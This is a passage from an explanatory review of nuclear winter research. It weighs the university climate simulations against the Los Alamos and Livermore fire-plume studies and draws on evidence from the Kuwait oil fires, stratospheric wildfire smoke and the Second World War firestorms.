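The large war produces thirty times as much soot as the small one but only about seven times as much cooling, mainly because each extra teragram of soot has less sunlight left to block. The share of direct sunlight that gets through the soot is *e*^(−τ), where τ is the optical depth, a measure of how strongly the soot blocks light. At an optical depth of 0.1, 90 percent of direct sunlight gets through, compared with 14 percent at an optical depth of 2, where doubling the soot can block at most the remaining 14 percent. Some scattered light also reaches the ground. In the simulations by Toon and colleagues, the average optical depth just after the war ranged from less than 0.1 for the smallest amount of soot to more than 2 for the largest.

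Half of the 150 Tg of soot would therefore cause much more than half the cooling. In 2008, Toon and colleagues calculated that 75 Tg would bring temperatures like those of the last ice age and cut rain and snow by more than a quarter. A critic who accepts the climate models but expects only mild cooling after the large war has to argue that the soot estimate is too high by far more than a factor of two.

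It also helps explain why the two models agree so well about the large war. The soot in WACCM4 absorbed about twice as much sunlight per gram as the soot in ModelE, yet the cooling in the first year and a half was nearly the same. The agreement is good evidence that 150 Tg of soot at that height would cause a severe winter, but Robock was an author of both studies, and both simulations began with the soot already there.

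A separate group at the University of Exeter also simulated the small war, starting with the same 5 Tg but using a different climate model. It found similar cooling to the American simulations but a faster recovery.

### What the researchers assume

The climate models calculate how the soot rises after the first few days, how winds spread it, how it falls out, and how temperature and rain respond. The researchers choose everything before that: the weapons, the targets, the fuel, how much of it burns, how much soot it makes, and how high the fires carry the soot.

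The starting height of the soot is the most disputed of these choices. The climate model does not simulate the fires. In ModelE, one grid cell over northern India or Pakistan measures roughly 440 by 480 kilometres, while a 15-kiloton weapon burns an area about 4 kilometres across. The model cannot represent the column of hot air above a single city, so the researchers place the soot at the height they expect the column to carry it to.

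Robock and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting the 5 Tg of soot much lower, at about 1 to 2 kilometres. Rain removed about half of it within 15 days, but the rest still rose into the stratosphere. This suggests that a lower start would weaken the winter without preventing it. However, they put all the soot in a single column of the grid or in a band around the world. They also warned that such a coarse grid might misrepresent the rise, because the real air movements are much smaller than a grid cell. Smoke from hundreds of separate fires over several days might mix with clean air and heat up less.

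The large war raises a further doubt about how high the smoke would rise. Glasstone and Dolan concluded from the mass fires of the Second World War that a firestorm needs at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre. The 180 Tg estimate implies an average of about 3, so many of the burned areas would probably fall short. Toon and colleagues reply that the threshold may not apply, because the wartime fires were much smaller than nuclear ones would be. They add that fires spreading with the wind can carry smoke very high. Los Alamos researchers challenged the smoke's starting height with a detailed simulation of a single fire. Toon and colleagues objected that the simulation used a thinly populated suburb with too little fuel.

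The researchers also treat the smoke as pure soot. Real smoke contains other carbon compounds, which could coat the soot particles, make them larger and bring them down sooner. Francesco Pausata and colleagues found in 2016 that adding these compounds shortened the time the soot stayed in the atmosphere. Coupe and colleagues acknowledge this finding but left the compounds out, partly because earlier estimates had counted only the soot.

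The 150 Tg of soot depends above all on the targets. Only 2,100 of the 4,400 weapons explode in the United States and Russia, although researchers usually call this a US-Russian war. The United States fires 1,100 at China, and Russia fires 200 each at France, Germany, India, Japan, Pakistan and the United Kingdom. For the climate simulations, the researchers released all the soot over the United States and Russia. This probably makes little difference to the average cooling, because the soot spreads around the world within weeks. But the total depends on burning crowded cities in Asia that might have no part in the war. The scenario also requires more warheads than all the nuclear-armed states together now have deployed. Toon and colleagues considered 180 Tg a low estimate for a war of this size, because the average warhead has a yield of more than 100 kilotons.

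They also argue that an attack on military targets would burn many cities anyway, because bases, ports, refineries and factories are often in or near them. They cite a study from the late 1980s in which Brian Bush, Richard Small and colleagues aimed 500-kiloton Soviet weapons at 3,030 bases, fuel depots, refineries and harbours in the United States. In the study, the weapons destroyed half of the country's urban area, although none was aimed at a city itself. By the formula of Toon and colleagues, the smoke was equivalent to about 21 Tg of soot, compared with 28 Tg from 1,000 weapons of 100 kilotons aimed at American cities.

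The comparison shows that cities might burn even in an attack not aimed at them, but also that such an attack makes much less soot per weapon. The 3,030 weapons produced about 7,000 tonnes each, a quarter of the 28,000 from each weapon aimed at cities, even though their yield was five times as large. Many of their targets were so close together that they amounted to only 348 separate sites. Bush and Small also left out missile silos, which could take a large share of the warheads in a real attack and are mostly in open country with little to burn. Other researchers have since re-estimated the soot using a more likely set of targets. Coupe and colleagues themselves describe the 150 Tg war as close to the worst case.

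## Why do the Los Alamos and Livermore studies find less cooling?

Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, two laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, have both studied the war between India and Pakistan with 100 small weapons. Both teams simulated burning districts to calculate how high the smoke would rise, instead of assuming a height. The Los Alamos team found that most of the smoke stayed low enough for rain to remove it, so the climate changed little. The Livermore team also found no global effect when the burning area held as little fuel as a suburb. But when they simulated fires in dense cities, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the world about as much as Robock and Toon had calculated, though for a shorter time.

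Much of the disagreement is about how much fuel the target cities contain and how quickly it would burn. Moisture in the air also matters, and the Los Alamos team left it out.

### The Los Alamos simulation

*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018) simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke, then put the resulting soot into a global climate model. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares these methods with those of Mills, Toon and colleagues, who in 2014 had simulated the same war with 5 Tg of soot.

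In the Los Alamos simulation, a 15-kiloton bomb explodes 324 metres above the ground, about half the height of the Hiroshima explosion, and starts fires at 400,000 points. One computer program simulates the movement of the air and another simulates the fire. The target is a suburb of Atlanta, Georgia. According to Hess, the researchers had data on the buildings and vegetation there, and because they worked for a nuclear weapons laboratory, they were reluctant to choose a foreign city.

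The cloud from the fireball rose to about 13 kilometres within three and a half minutes, but most of the smoke from the fires stayed lower. The 100 fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, most of it below 9 kilometres, where rain removed 78 percent within two months. Only about 6 percent of the soot had reached the stratosphere by the end of the 40-minute fire simulation. In the simulation by Mills and colleagues, 60 to 70 percent reached it within a couple of weeks.

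Reisner and colleagues ran the climate model several times with slightly different starting weather, both with and without the soot, to separate the soot's effect from natural variation. None of the runs produced a nuclear winter. The change in global temperature was detectable only in the first five years and was much smaller than in the earlier studies. The cooling was mostly in the far north, which would limit the harm to farming.

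They also ran the model with 5 Tg of soot placed between about 9 and 13 kilometres, as the earlier studies had, and got similar cooling. Both groups used the same climate model, so this does not independently check the model. It does show that they disagree about the soot that goes into the model, not about what soot at that height would do.

### Two ways of counting soot

The Los Alamos total of 3.7 Tg can't be compared directly with the 5 Tg in the earlier studies because the two teams counted soot differently. Reisner and colleagues counted all the burned fuel as soot, which they later said overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100. If the Los Alamos fires had produced 20 kilograms of soot per tonne of fuel, as Toon and colleagues assume, the total would have been only about 0.07 Tg.

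The difference in the fuel burned is just as large. If the 3.7 Tg of soot came from 3.7 million tonnes of fuel, each of the 100 Los Alamos fires burned about 37,000 tonnes. That is roughly 1 percent of the 3 million or so tonnes that the formula of Toon and colleagues gives for a weapon of the same size on a district as crowded as wartime Hamburg.

With a realistic amount of soot, fires like these would cool the climate even less than the Los Alamos team reported in its main result. But a fire that burns so little fuel is a poor guide to what would happen in a dense city. Robock, Toon and their colleague Charles Bardeen directed most of their criticism at this problem in a comment published in 2019.

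### The fuel in the target area

Robock and his co-authors calculated that the 13 square kilometres at the centre of the Los Alamos target held only 0.14 grams of fuel per square centimetre. The whole simulated area, 10 kilometres on each side, averaged 0.91 grams. Both figures are below Glasstone and Dolan's firestorm threshold of 4 grams. The hundred districts in India and Pakistan used in the earlier studies each had more than ten times as much fuel as the Los Alamos target. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues, including Toon and Bardeen, 2020) places the simulated explosion over the neighbourhood of an Atlanta country club.

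The Los Alamos team responded with two more simulations, one with 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre and one with 72, which is near the top of the range that Toon and colleagues calculated for the 50 most crowded targets in India and Pakistan.

| Fuel load | Soot from 100 fires, if all burned fuel became soot | Share in the stratosphere after 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| about 1 g/cm² (original study) | 3.7 Tg | about 6% |
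| 4 g/cm² | 8.5 Tg | about 5% |
| 72 g/cm² | 24 Tg | about 6% |

With 72 times the fuel, the fires produced only about six times the soot, so the share of the fuel that burned must have fallen to about a twelfth of what it was. Hess reports that the team attributes this to intense fires using up oxygen faster than the surrounding air can replace it.

If the oxygen limit is real, dense cities would produce much less soot. At 20 kilograms of soot per tonne of fuel, 100 weapons would produce only about 0.5 Tg even at the highest fuel load simulated, a tenth of what Robock and Toon assume. However, the simulation covered only 40 minutes, and fuel that had not burned by then could have burned later as fresh air reached it. The fires in Hiroshima and Hamburg eventually consumed nearly everything in the area. The extra runs are better evidence that dense fuel burns slowly than that most of it never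 burns.

### Wood, concrete and firestorms

Robock, Toon and Bardeen also objected that the Los Alamos team had simulated the wrong kind of fire. They argued that the worst case was a firestorm like those in Hiroshima, Hamburg and Dresden, and that until the team showed its model could produce one, no one could tell what its results meant for the climate.

Reisner, Koo and colleagues (2019), in their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, conceded that the original simulation had not produced a firestorm. They argued that one was unlikely in the dense cities of India and Pakistan because most of the buildings are concrete, whereas Hiroshima's were largely wooden. The blast would also turn many concrete buildings into rubble, which would cover their contents and keep air from reaching the flames. The debris at the centre of the explosion would smoulder, with a ring of stronger fires around it.

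Their second new simulation did create conditions like those of a firestorm, with air rushing inward and upward at nearly 180 metres per second. The absence of rubble favoured burning, yet the fire put no larger a share of its soot into the stratosphere within 40 minutes than the weak suburban fire did. This is some evidence against the view that a firestorm alone is enough to carry smoke that high. However, the simulated air was dry, and later work suggests that even very hot plumes need moisture to reach the stratosphere.

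A concrete building does not burn, but the furniture, clothing, plastics and stored goods inside it can, and it is unclear how much of them would. Toon and colleagues count these contents as fuel. The Los Alamos team expects rubble to keep much more of this fuel from burning than Toon and colleagues do. Neither group had surveyed Indian or Pakistani cities building by building. Hess reports that the Los Alamos team looked at satellite images, and he calls for ground surveys of both the insides and outsides of buildings.

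### Wind

A strong wind tilts the column of smoke and mixes it with cooler air, so less of it reaches great heights. Wartime observations suggest that firestorms form only when the wind is below about 3.6 metres per second. The critics said that the Los Alamos team had used too strong a wind. The team replied that its surface wind was 2.4 metres per second. A year later, Redfern and colleagues still gave it as 6 metres per second, and the two sides do not seem to have reconciled the figures.

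Redfern and colleagues simulated fires in a bed of dry logging debris at different wind speeds. For a fire 2 kilometres in radius, about the size of the Hiroshima fire, 15 percent of the smoke rose above 9 kilometres in a wind of 0.5 metres per second. The share fell to 9 percent at 2.5 metres per second, 1.6 percent at 5, and almost zero at 7.5. Wind had much less effect on a fire 4 kilometres in radius, where the share ranged from about 2 to 6 percent.

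So the difference between 2.4 and 6 metres per second could considerably change the result for a small fire. Their fires are only a rough guide to a burning city. The debris held 1.3 grams of fuel per square centimetre, no firestorm formed, and most of the fuel in the ignited area burned within minutes.

### Heat from cloud formation

The Los Alamos team assumed that the air was dry. In moist air, water vapour condenses as the smoke rises and cools, and this releases heat that pushes the smoke higher. Large thunderstorms get their height this way. Robock, Toon and Bardeen argued that the team had left out one of the main forces that would lift the soot, and they pointed to wildfires whose smoke had reached the stratosphere.

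The team agreed that the question needed more research but did not accept that moisture would necessarily put more soot into the stratosphere. Clouds also produce rain, which could wash out more than the 20 percent of soot that Mills and colleagues allowed for.

Redfern and colleagues found that humidity had a large effect in their simulations of logging-debris fires. When they raised the relative humidity from zero to 75 percent, the share of the smaller fire's smoke that rose above 9 kilometres increased from 9 to 31 percent. The share above 12 kilometres, where the stratosphere began in their model, increased from 0.2 to 7 percent. At 25 percent humidity, slightly less smoke stayed above 9 kilometres than in the dry case, because sinking air and rain carried some of it back down. In their model, smoke moved with the air but raindrops could not collect it, so the simulations could not fully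 test the Los Alamos objection about rain.

In 2022, two atmospheric scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, explained why dry smoke doesn't reach the stratosphere. Rising dry air cools by about 10 °C per kilometre, while the air around it is typically about 6 °C cooler with each kilometre of height. The temperature difference between the plume and the surrounding air therefore shrinks by about 4 °C per kilometre, and the plume stops rising when the difference reaches zero. To rise from 1 kilometre to the tropical stratosphere, at about 15 kilometres, the smoke would have to start 14 × 4 = 56 °C warmer than the air around it.

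That requirement assumes that no cool air mixes into the plume. Mixing raises it, but less for wide fires than for narrow ones. The plume from a fire with a radius of 10 kilometres must start about 66 °C warmer than the surrounding air, compared with about 300 °C for a radius of 1 kilometre. When the Berkeley researchers simulated fires as hot as historical firestorms, the plumes were only about 20 to 30 °C warmer than their surroundings at that height. Even in the best case, dry plumes had at most half the excess warmth they needed.

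They also recreated the atmosphere from the Los Alamos study and added moisture. They used a fire 2 kilometres in radius and estimated its heat from the original suburb's fuel load. In dry air, the smoke settled at about 5 kilometres, much as the Los Alamos team had found. At 70 percent humidity, it rose to 12 kilometres, the bottom of the stratosphere in that model. Any humidity above about 50 percent was enough for the smoke to reach the stratosphere.

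This is the strongest objection to the Los Alamos result because it does not depend on putting more fuel in the target area, though it does assume that the fire gives off steady heat for an hour. The Berkeley researchers showed that air from such a fire can reach the stratosphere, but they did not simulate how rain would affect the soot inside the cloud, so they could not say how much soot would still be in that air.

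### The length of the simulation

The last criticism was that a 40-minute simulation is too short. The fires in Hiroshima, Hamburg and Tokyo burned for many hours. The team replied that a short simulation is appropriate because most of the soot that can reach the upper atmosphere comes out early. They argued that paper and other light materials burn quickly and drive the strongest updraughts, while furniture and heavy timber burn or smoulder for longer but produce less heat to lift their smoke. They added that this early burning warms the air above the fire, which makes it harder for later smoke to rise.

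This would be convincing for a suburb with little fuel. In a dense city, most of the fuel is heavy, and in the team's own simulation with 72 grams per square centimetre, nearly all of it was still unburned at the end. A simulation of several hours would show whether the fire then died down, as the team expects, or kept sending up smoke.

A short run also ends before self-lofting can take effect, because sunlight takes days to carry soot upwards. The team's climate model covers that stage, but its soot started lower and thinner than in the earlier studies, and rain removed most of it before sunlight could lift it. Robock and colleagues ran a test with soot starting near the ground, but they released much more than the Los Alamos fires would have produced and used a coarser model, so their test does not settle whether such thin soot would still rise.

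### The Livermore simulation

Wagman and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, also combined a detailed model of individual smoke plumes with a global climate model. They assumed that fires were already burning, whereas the Los Alamos team calculated how an explosion sets a city alight. They then varied the fuel load and the weather and simulated how high the smoke rose. Their plume model included moisture.

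At 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, the smoke stayed in the lower atmosphere, soon disappeared and had no effect on the average global climate. At 16 grams, with 100 simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, the soot reached the stratosphere and blocked sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier studies. ZME Science, a popular science site, reports that the world cooled by 1 to 1.5 °C, about three times the effect of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo.

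According to the Berkeley researchers, the Livermore team also ran its model without the heat from condensation, and the soot collected at about 8 kilometres instead of 15. Two groups with different models have therefore found that moisture can determine whether a firestorm's smoke reaches the stratosphere.

In the Livermore model, that takes between 1 and 16 grams of fuel per square centimetre. The amount must also depend on how fast the fuel burns. The Livermore fires released between 10 and 160 kilowatts of heat per square metre. The Berkeley researchers got 40 kilowatts per square metre from only 0.91 grams of fuel per square centimetre by assuming that it burned in about an hour. This probably explains why their smoke rose so much higher than Livermore's at nearly the same fuel load.

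In simulations of extreme wildfires presented in 2026, storm clouds formed abruptly once the fire gave off more than about 50 kilowatts per square metre, which suggests a similar threshold. Estimates for Second World War firestorms fall on both sides of that figure, at about 20 for Hiroshima and 70 for Hamburg. The threshold probably varies with the weather and the size of the fire, but if there is one, a modest error in the fuel load or burning time could make the difference between predicting a severe effect on the climate and predicting almost none.

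The Livermore study supports Robock and Toon on how high the smoke would rise, but only if the target districts contain as much fuel as Robock and Toon think and the fuel burns in firestorms. The Livermore team assumed the same 5 Tg of soot per 100 fires to make its results comparable with the earlier ones, so the study is not independent evidence about the amount of soot. Its finding of 1 to 1.5 °C of cooling depends on a soot estimate that the Los Alamos team disputes.

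### Larger weapons and a US-Russian war

All of these simulations used fires from small weapons, and the Los Alamos and Livermore climate results are for a regional war with a total yield of 1.5 megatons. The war that produces 150 Tg of soot in the simulations by Coupe and colleagues has about 300 times that yield. Using the Los Alamos study as evidence that a US-Russian war would not cause a nuclear winter is therefore an extrapolation, which could underestimate or overestimate the cooling.

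Some differences would help the smoke rise. A 100-kiloton weapon burns a wider area, so less of the surrounding cool air reaches the middle of the plume. The stratosphere also begins lower in the north than over India, at about 11 kilometres at the latitude of Hamburg. According to the Berkeley calculation, a dry plume near the poles that does not mix with the surrounding air must start about 40 °C warmer than that air to reach the stratosphere, a much smaller difference than in the tropics.

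The fuel load, however, suggests less cooling. It averages about 3 grams per square centimetre in the 4,400-weapon war, close to the lower end of the Livermore range, where smoke did not rise high enough to have much effect on the climate. If the Livermore results hold for larger fires, soot from the densest city centres might reach the stratosphere while much of the rest rained out. The total reaching the stratosphere could then be well below 150 Tg but still enough to cause serious cooling.

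Jon Reisner, the Los Alamos study's lead author, said in a 2019 seminar that his simulations could not produce a firestorm over Los Angeles or Chicago even with a 100-kiloton weapon, according to Hess. He did not rule out a significant effect on the climate, but estimated that it would take attacks on at least 50 to 100 cities within a region. A full-scale war between the United States and Russia could easily exceed that number.

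A crude calculation shows that the Los Alamos lofting figure alone does not make a large war harmless. Toon and colleagues' 180 Tg is the soot left after early rain, so the fires would first produce about 225 Tg. If only 6 percent of that reached the stratosphere, it would be about 14 Tg, slightly less than the amount that cooled the world by 2 °C in the simulations of a larger war between India and Pakistan. More could follow through self-lofting, because the 6 percent counts only smoke that arrives within 40 minutes. The Los Alamos team would, however, expect much less soot in the first place. The 150 Tg scenario would have a negligible effect only if the fires both made far less soot and lifted less of it.

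### Institutional ties

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, helped fund both the 2018 Los Alamos study and the Livermore study. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, written for the Arms Control Association, Ross (2025) argues that the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear policy and that this has shaped how their scientists judge the risks. He says these scientists do not collaborate with university researchers, who learn of their work only from conferences and publications.

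University scientists also have commitments. According to Ross, many of them believe their findings weaken the case for being able to strike first, because the resulting climate change could destroy the attacker. He traces the dispute to the 1980s, when Carl Sagan used nuclear winter to argue against a first-strike strategy and Edward Teller of Livermore called him a propagandist.

These ties are a good reason to check assumptions, especially those that change the answer. Institutional reluctance to target a foreign city directly affected the science at Los Alamos, where it helped put the simulated bomb over an American suburb. But the ties are not evidence about how high smoke rises, and the Livermore team, which also works for a weapons laboratory, found that soot from dense urban fires could reach the stratosphere. Ross himself writes that criticism of the university researchers is often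 legitimate and that many uncertainties remain.

### Why the National Academies did not choose a side

The National Academies' committee had access to classified information about models of the smoke from nuclear attacks during the first phase of its work. In the report that it published in June 2025, it still did not say whose estimate was better. Its reasons are clearest from its judgements on the separate steps between an attack and its effects, set out by the National Academies as follows:

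| Step | What the committee concluded |
|---|---|
| Weapons and targets | The number of explosions could be much higher or lower than in any scenario. States would more likely use about half of their arsenals than all of them. |
| Fuel | Researchers know much less about what would burn in cities, suburbs and industrial areas than in forests and grassland. Fires of the 1940s may be a poor guide to modern cities. |
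| Ignition and spread | Existing models handle rubble, humidity and terrain badly. A blast can put out flames, but it can also start new fires and leave debris smouldering. |
| Soot | The amount of soot per tonne of fuel is highly uncertain, as is its proportion to other carbon compounds in the smoke. |
| Height of the smoke | Intense fires can send material into the upper part of the weather layer or the lower stratosphere, but models cannot predict the height reliably. How much soot rain removes is a major unknown. |
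| Climate | Scientists understand the climate system relatively well and can simulate it. |
| Ecosystems and society | Knowledge is much weaker, partly because the outcome depends on how people respond. |

The committee placed some of the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their emissions, where the two sides disagree most. It concluded that no one could calculate precise outcomes for a given war without better data and tested models. It recommended that researchers stop relying on simple assumptions about the starting height of the smoke, which the Rutgers and Colorado groups have used. It also recommended that models of rising smoke include moisture, clouds and the removal of soot by rain, which the Los Alamos simulation lacked.

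The committee proposed four scenarios for future modelling, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. The largest has fewer than half the explosions of the 4,400-weapon war. The committee also wanted a realistic mix of urban and other targets, which would probably reduce the soot further. These scenarios are starting points for research, and the committee gave no soot totals or temperatures for them.

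The National Academies' main proposal was a series of model intercomparison projects, in which several groups run the same case through different models and compare the results. Climate scientists already use this method to find out whether a result comes from the physics or from one team's choices. The National Academies suggest a separate comparison for each stage, from fuel and fire to smoke, climate and crops, with each passing a range of results to the next. For the present dispute, the most useful comparison would give every group the same city, weather and burning time, and then measure how much soot reached the stratosphere in each model.

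The United Nations' Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War is preparing a wider assessment of the physical and social effects, from the local to the planetary scale. Ross expects its report in 2027. It would be the first United Nations study of the environmental effects of nuclear war since 1988.

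## What do the Kuwait oil fires, wildfires and volcanoes show?

Several real events test parts of the nuclear winter models. Oil wells burned in Kuwait in 1991, wildfires have sent smoke into the stratosphere, bombers burned dozens of cities in the Second World War, and volcanoes have cooled the world many times. These events give good support to the theory's account of what happens once soot is high in the atmosphere, but they are a poor guide to how much soot a burning city would produce and how high the fire would carry it.

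### The Kuwait oil fires

Iraqi troops retreating from Kuwait in February 1991 damaged or destroyed 749 oil wells, storage tanks and refineries, and set 610 of them on fire. Before most of the fires began, Carl Sagan had warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil might reach the upper atmosphere and damage harvests across much of South Asia. MEES's *Environmental Damage of Kuwaiti Oil Fires Deemed 'Insignificant'* (1992), a report in an oil industry newsletter, mentions many earlier predictions of harm to the entire planet.

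Hobbs and Radke (1992), in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, used two research aircraft to measure the smoke in May and June 1991, when about 4.6 million barrels of oil were burning each day. The fires produced about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, a twentieth of the amount in some worst-case predictions. At that rate, the fires would have taken about four years to produce the 5 million tonnes (5 Tg) of soot that Robock and Toon expect from a small nuclear war.

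The smoke also stayed well below the stratosphere, which starts at about 13 kilometres in that region. The aircraft never found smoke above 6 kilometres, even after it had travelled 1,600 kilometres over two days. At such low altitudes, clouds and rain probably removed the smoke within days. Hobbs and Radke concluded that the fires had an insignificant effect on the global climate.

Near the fires, though, the smoke did block sunlight, and its thickest parts let through only about 10 percent of it. In Bahrain, some 400 kilometres away, May 1991 was about 4 °C colder than normal and the coldest May in 35 years. Sagan was wrong about how high the smoke would rise, but he was right that thick smoke cools the ground beneath it.

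Richard Small, who had earlier studied the smoke from attacks on American military targets, and a British team led by Keith Browning both correctly predicted in 1991 that the smoke would stay low. The air over the Gulf often contained inversions, layers in which the temperature rises with height or barely changes. Inversions stop weak plumes from rising, and the Kuwaiti fires were not intense enough to push smoke through them.

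Defenders of the nuclear winter theory usually reply that hundreds of separate well fires are not equivalent to one mass fire, and some arithmetic supports them. Burning 4.6 million barrels of oil a day releases roughly 320 gigawatts of heat, similar to the 260 or so released by the Hiroshima firestorm (about 20 kilowatts per square metre over 13 square kilometres). But the heat in Hiroshima rose from one continuous area, while in Kuwait it rose from several hundred fires scattered across oil fields north and south of the capital, each giving off less than 1 gigawatt. Cool air mixes into a narrow plume much faster than into a wide one.

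The Kuwait oil fires are therefore weak evidence about firestorms. They are better evidence about the many scattered fires that a large war would probably start in refineries, fuel depots and thinly built districts.

The smoke was also a rare chance to observe self-lofting from a low starting height. Near noon, sunlight heated the smoke at a rate of about 25 °C a day. Hobbs and Radke observed some self-lofting, but it did not carry the smoke very high. This casts some doubt on the test in which Robock and colleagues released soot 1 to 2 kilometres above the ground and found that about half of it reached the stratosphere.

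However, the Kuwaiti smoke was unusually salty. About 30 percent of its mass was salt, from brine that came up the wells with the oil, and some plumes contained so much salt that they were white. Cloud droplets formed easily on the particles, which helped rain remove them. Smoke from a burning city would contain much less salt.

### How much soot burning oil makes

The Kuwait fires also let researchers check the soot yield, the share of burned fuel that becomes soot. In 1990 the TTAPS team had assumed a yield of 3 to 10 percent for petroleum, with an average of 6 percent. Hobbs and Radke measured only 0.3 to 0.6 percent in the combined smoke from the wells. *Chemical composition of emissions from the Kuwait oil fires*, by Ferek, Hobbs and colleagues, reports that smoke particles weighed 2 percent as much as the fuel and that about a fifth of that was soot, which gives a matching yield of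 about 0.4 percent.

Burning pools of oil resemble a bombed fuel depot more closely than burning jets of oil from a well do, because less air reaches the flames. Hobbs and Radke measured two pool fires, which turned 1.6 and 2.8 percent of the oil into soot. They concluded that the nuclear winter calculations might assume too much soot.

Replacing the 6 percent yield for petroleum with 2.2 percent, the average of the two pool fires, would reduce total soot in the 1990 calculation by only about a fifth, because petroleum products supplied only about 34 percent of it. Toon and colleagues now use an average of 2 percent for all the fuel in a city. This is close to the pool-fire average, but a city also contains a lot of wood, which makes less soot than oil, so the measurements suggest that 2 percent is possible and perhaps somewhat high. They don't establish the yield of a burning apartment block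 full of furniture and plastics.

### Wildfire smoke in the stratosphere

The heat of a large wildfire can create a thunderstorm, called a pyrocumulonimbus. On 12 August 2017, one or more of these storms over British Columbia carried enough smoke into the stratosphere for satellites to track it for eight months. *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere* (Yu, Toon, Bardeen, Robock and colleagues, 2019) compared the satellite observations with a climate model.

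Australia's fires of 2019–20 produced an even larger plume. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of the plume's mass and soot content from a later study by Yu.

| | British Columbia, 2017 | Australia, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke in the stratosphere | 0.3 Tg | 0.9 Tg |
| Share of soot in the smoke | 2% | 2.5% |
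| Mass of soot | about 6,000 tonnes | about 22,500 tonnes |
| Starting height | 12–13 km | about 15 km |
| Greatest height after self-lofting | 23 km | about 35 km |
| How long the effects lasted | smoke fell to 37% in about 150 days; the standard model gave 250 | about six months of warming and ozone loss in the southern stratosphere, by model estimates |

The British Columbia smoke took about two months to climb from 12 to 23 kilometres. In the University of Colorado's *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019), Toon said researchers had predicted this kind of rise in the 1980s but had never observed it before.

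The agreement between model and satellite is weaker evidence than it seems, because Yu and colleagues chose the soot share that best reproduced the rise. With 1 percent soot, the simulated smoke reached only 18 kilometres, and with 5 percent it reached 25. But two other observations support their choice. Smoke from a 2013 California wildfire contained a similar share of soot. The model also reproduced the spread of the smoke towards the tropics. When Yu and colleagues switched off the heating by soot, the simulated winds instead carried the smoke quickly towards the pole, where it left the stratosphere.

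Self-lofting therefore does occur, even with far less soot than a city fire might produce. Toon and colleagues' formula gives about 47,000 tonnes of soot for one 15-kiloton weapon on a crowded district, nearly eight times as much as the British Columbia plume contained. City smoke should also have a higher share of soot than forest smoke, so it would heat up faster.

The observations don't extend to the heights in the war simulations, where soot rises to 50 kilometres or more and so stays up for years. They also can't be used to test the cooling at the ground. Pengfei Yu said in Popular Science's *Recent wildfire smoke was so devastating, scientists used it to study nuclear winter* that the plume was around 10,000 times smaller than the smoke from a nuclear war. The plume contained about 800 times less soot than the smoke in the 5 Tg war and 25,000 times less than in the 150 Tg war.

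The smoke's observed lifetime was also 40 percent shorter than in the standard model, probably because sunlight and ozone broke down the organic compounds that made up 98 percent of it. Soot resists these reactions, so a cloud made mostly of soot would not shrink in the same way. Toon nevertheless said that the cooling in a nuclear winter might be somewhat shorter than the models had predicted.

Yu and colleagues also found that the organic compounds in this plume lasted for months. Most nuclear winter studies leave such compounds out, assuming they vanish quickly. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Towering Wildfire Clouds Are Affecting the Stratosphere, and the Climate* reports that researchers found extremely thick coatings, apparently organic, on soot particles from wildfires. This gives some support to the finding by Pausata and colleagues that such compounds could bring soot down sooner.

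Season could also matter. Both plumes rose in strong summer sunlight, and war simulations usually start in May. Cheung and colleagues used a Canadian climate model to simulate a war in the first week of January that released 12 to 24 Tg of soot over the United States and Russia at the usual height. More than two-thirds of the soot stayed below about 15 kilometres and disappeared in the first year. In the 12 Tg case, the heated air above warmed the surface by about 0.4 °C on average in the first northern summer, before longer-lasting cooling began.

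Their model represents the stratosphere only coarsely, so it may underestimate the soot's rise. In the model, doubling the soot from 12 to 24 Tg more than doubled the peak amount above 15 kilometres, from 2.0 to 5.2 Tg. No observed plume shows how well a large mass of soot would rise in the weak sunlight of a northern winter.

These plumes do little to settle the main dispute with Los Alamos, which is about whether city fires would carry much soot close to the stratosphere. Yu and colleagues began their simulation with the British Columbia smoke already at 12 kilometres. Scientists study these plumes because they rose that high, whereas most wildfires never send smoke into the stratosphere. Forest smoke is also a poor guide to how much soot a burning city would produce, because a forest contains different fuel and burns with a different supply of air.

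### The bombed cities of the Second World War

The closest real examples of what the models describe are the firestorms in Hamburg in July 1943 and Hiroshima in August 1945, which burned nearly everything in their path. Nagasaki had no comparable firestorm.

The evidence on smoke is much poorer. Nobody measured how much soot these fires made. Aircrews over Japan reported that turbulent columns of oily smoke threw a bomber 1,500 metres upwards in a few seconds, but this does not establish how high the smoke finally rose. A 1986 volume from the National Academies includes a table of great city fires since London in 1666, but describes most of the data as anecdotal.

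*Did Smoke From City Fires in World War II Cause Global Cooling?* (Robock and Zambri, 2018) looked for an effect of that smoke on the world's climate. Between 3 February and 9 August 1945, American bombers burned 461 square kilometres in 69 Japanese cities. Hiroshima and Nagasaki produced less than 5 percent of the smoke. Bombing destroyed another 205 square kilometres in Germany, but this took several years, and high explosives did much of the damage.

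Robock and Zambri used a version of the formula for nuclear war to estimate that the fires in Japan put about 0.5 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. Their total implies about 16 grams of fuel per square centimetre, or 74 million tonnes over the whole burned area. The paper prints a fuel load a hundred times smaller, but this is probably an error in the units, because that load would give only 0.005 Tg. If 1.6 percent of the fuel became soot, the fires produced about 1.2 Tg. Rain would remove a fifth of it, and they assumed that half of the remainder reached the stratosphere. They chose a half because the raids took place at night, some of the fires went out before daylight, and the spring sun was weak.

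They call this estimate extremely uncertain and know of no observation of smoke from the wartime fires entering the stratosphere directly. Their nearest comparison is the 2001 Chisholm forest fire in Canada, which put about as much smoke there as they would expect from one firestorm the size of Hiroshima's.

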